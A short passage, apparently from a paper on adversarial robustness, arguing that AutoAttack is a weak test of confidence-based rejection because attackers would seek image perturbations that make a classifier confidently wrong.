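AutoAttack may also be too easy a test of confidence, because it succeeds as soon as the answer is wrong, however unsure the classifier is. Someone attacking a system that rejects uncertain answers would look for changes to the image that make the classifier confident in a wrong answer.
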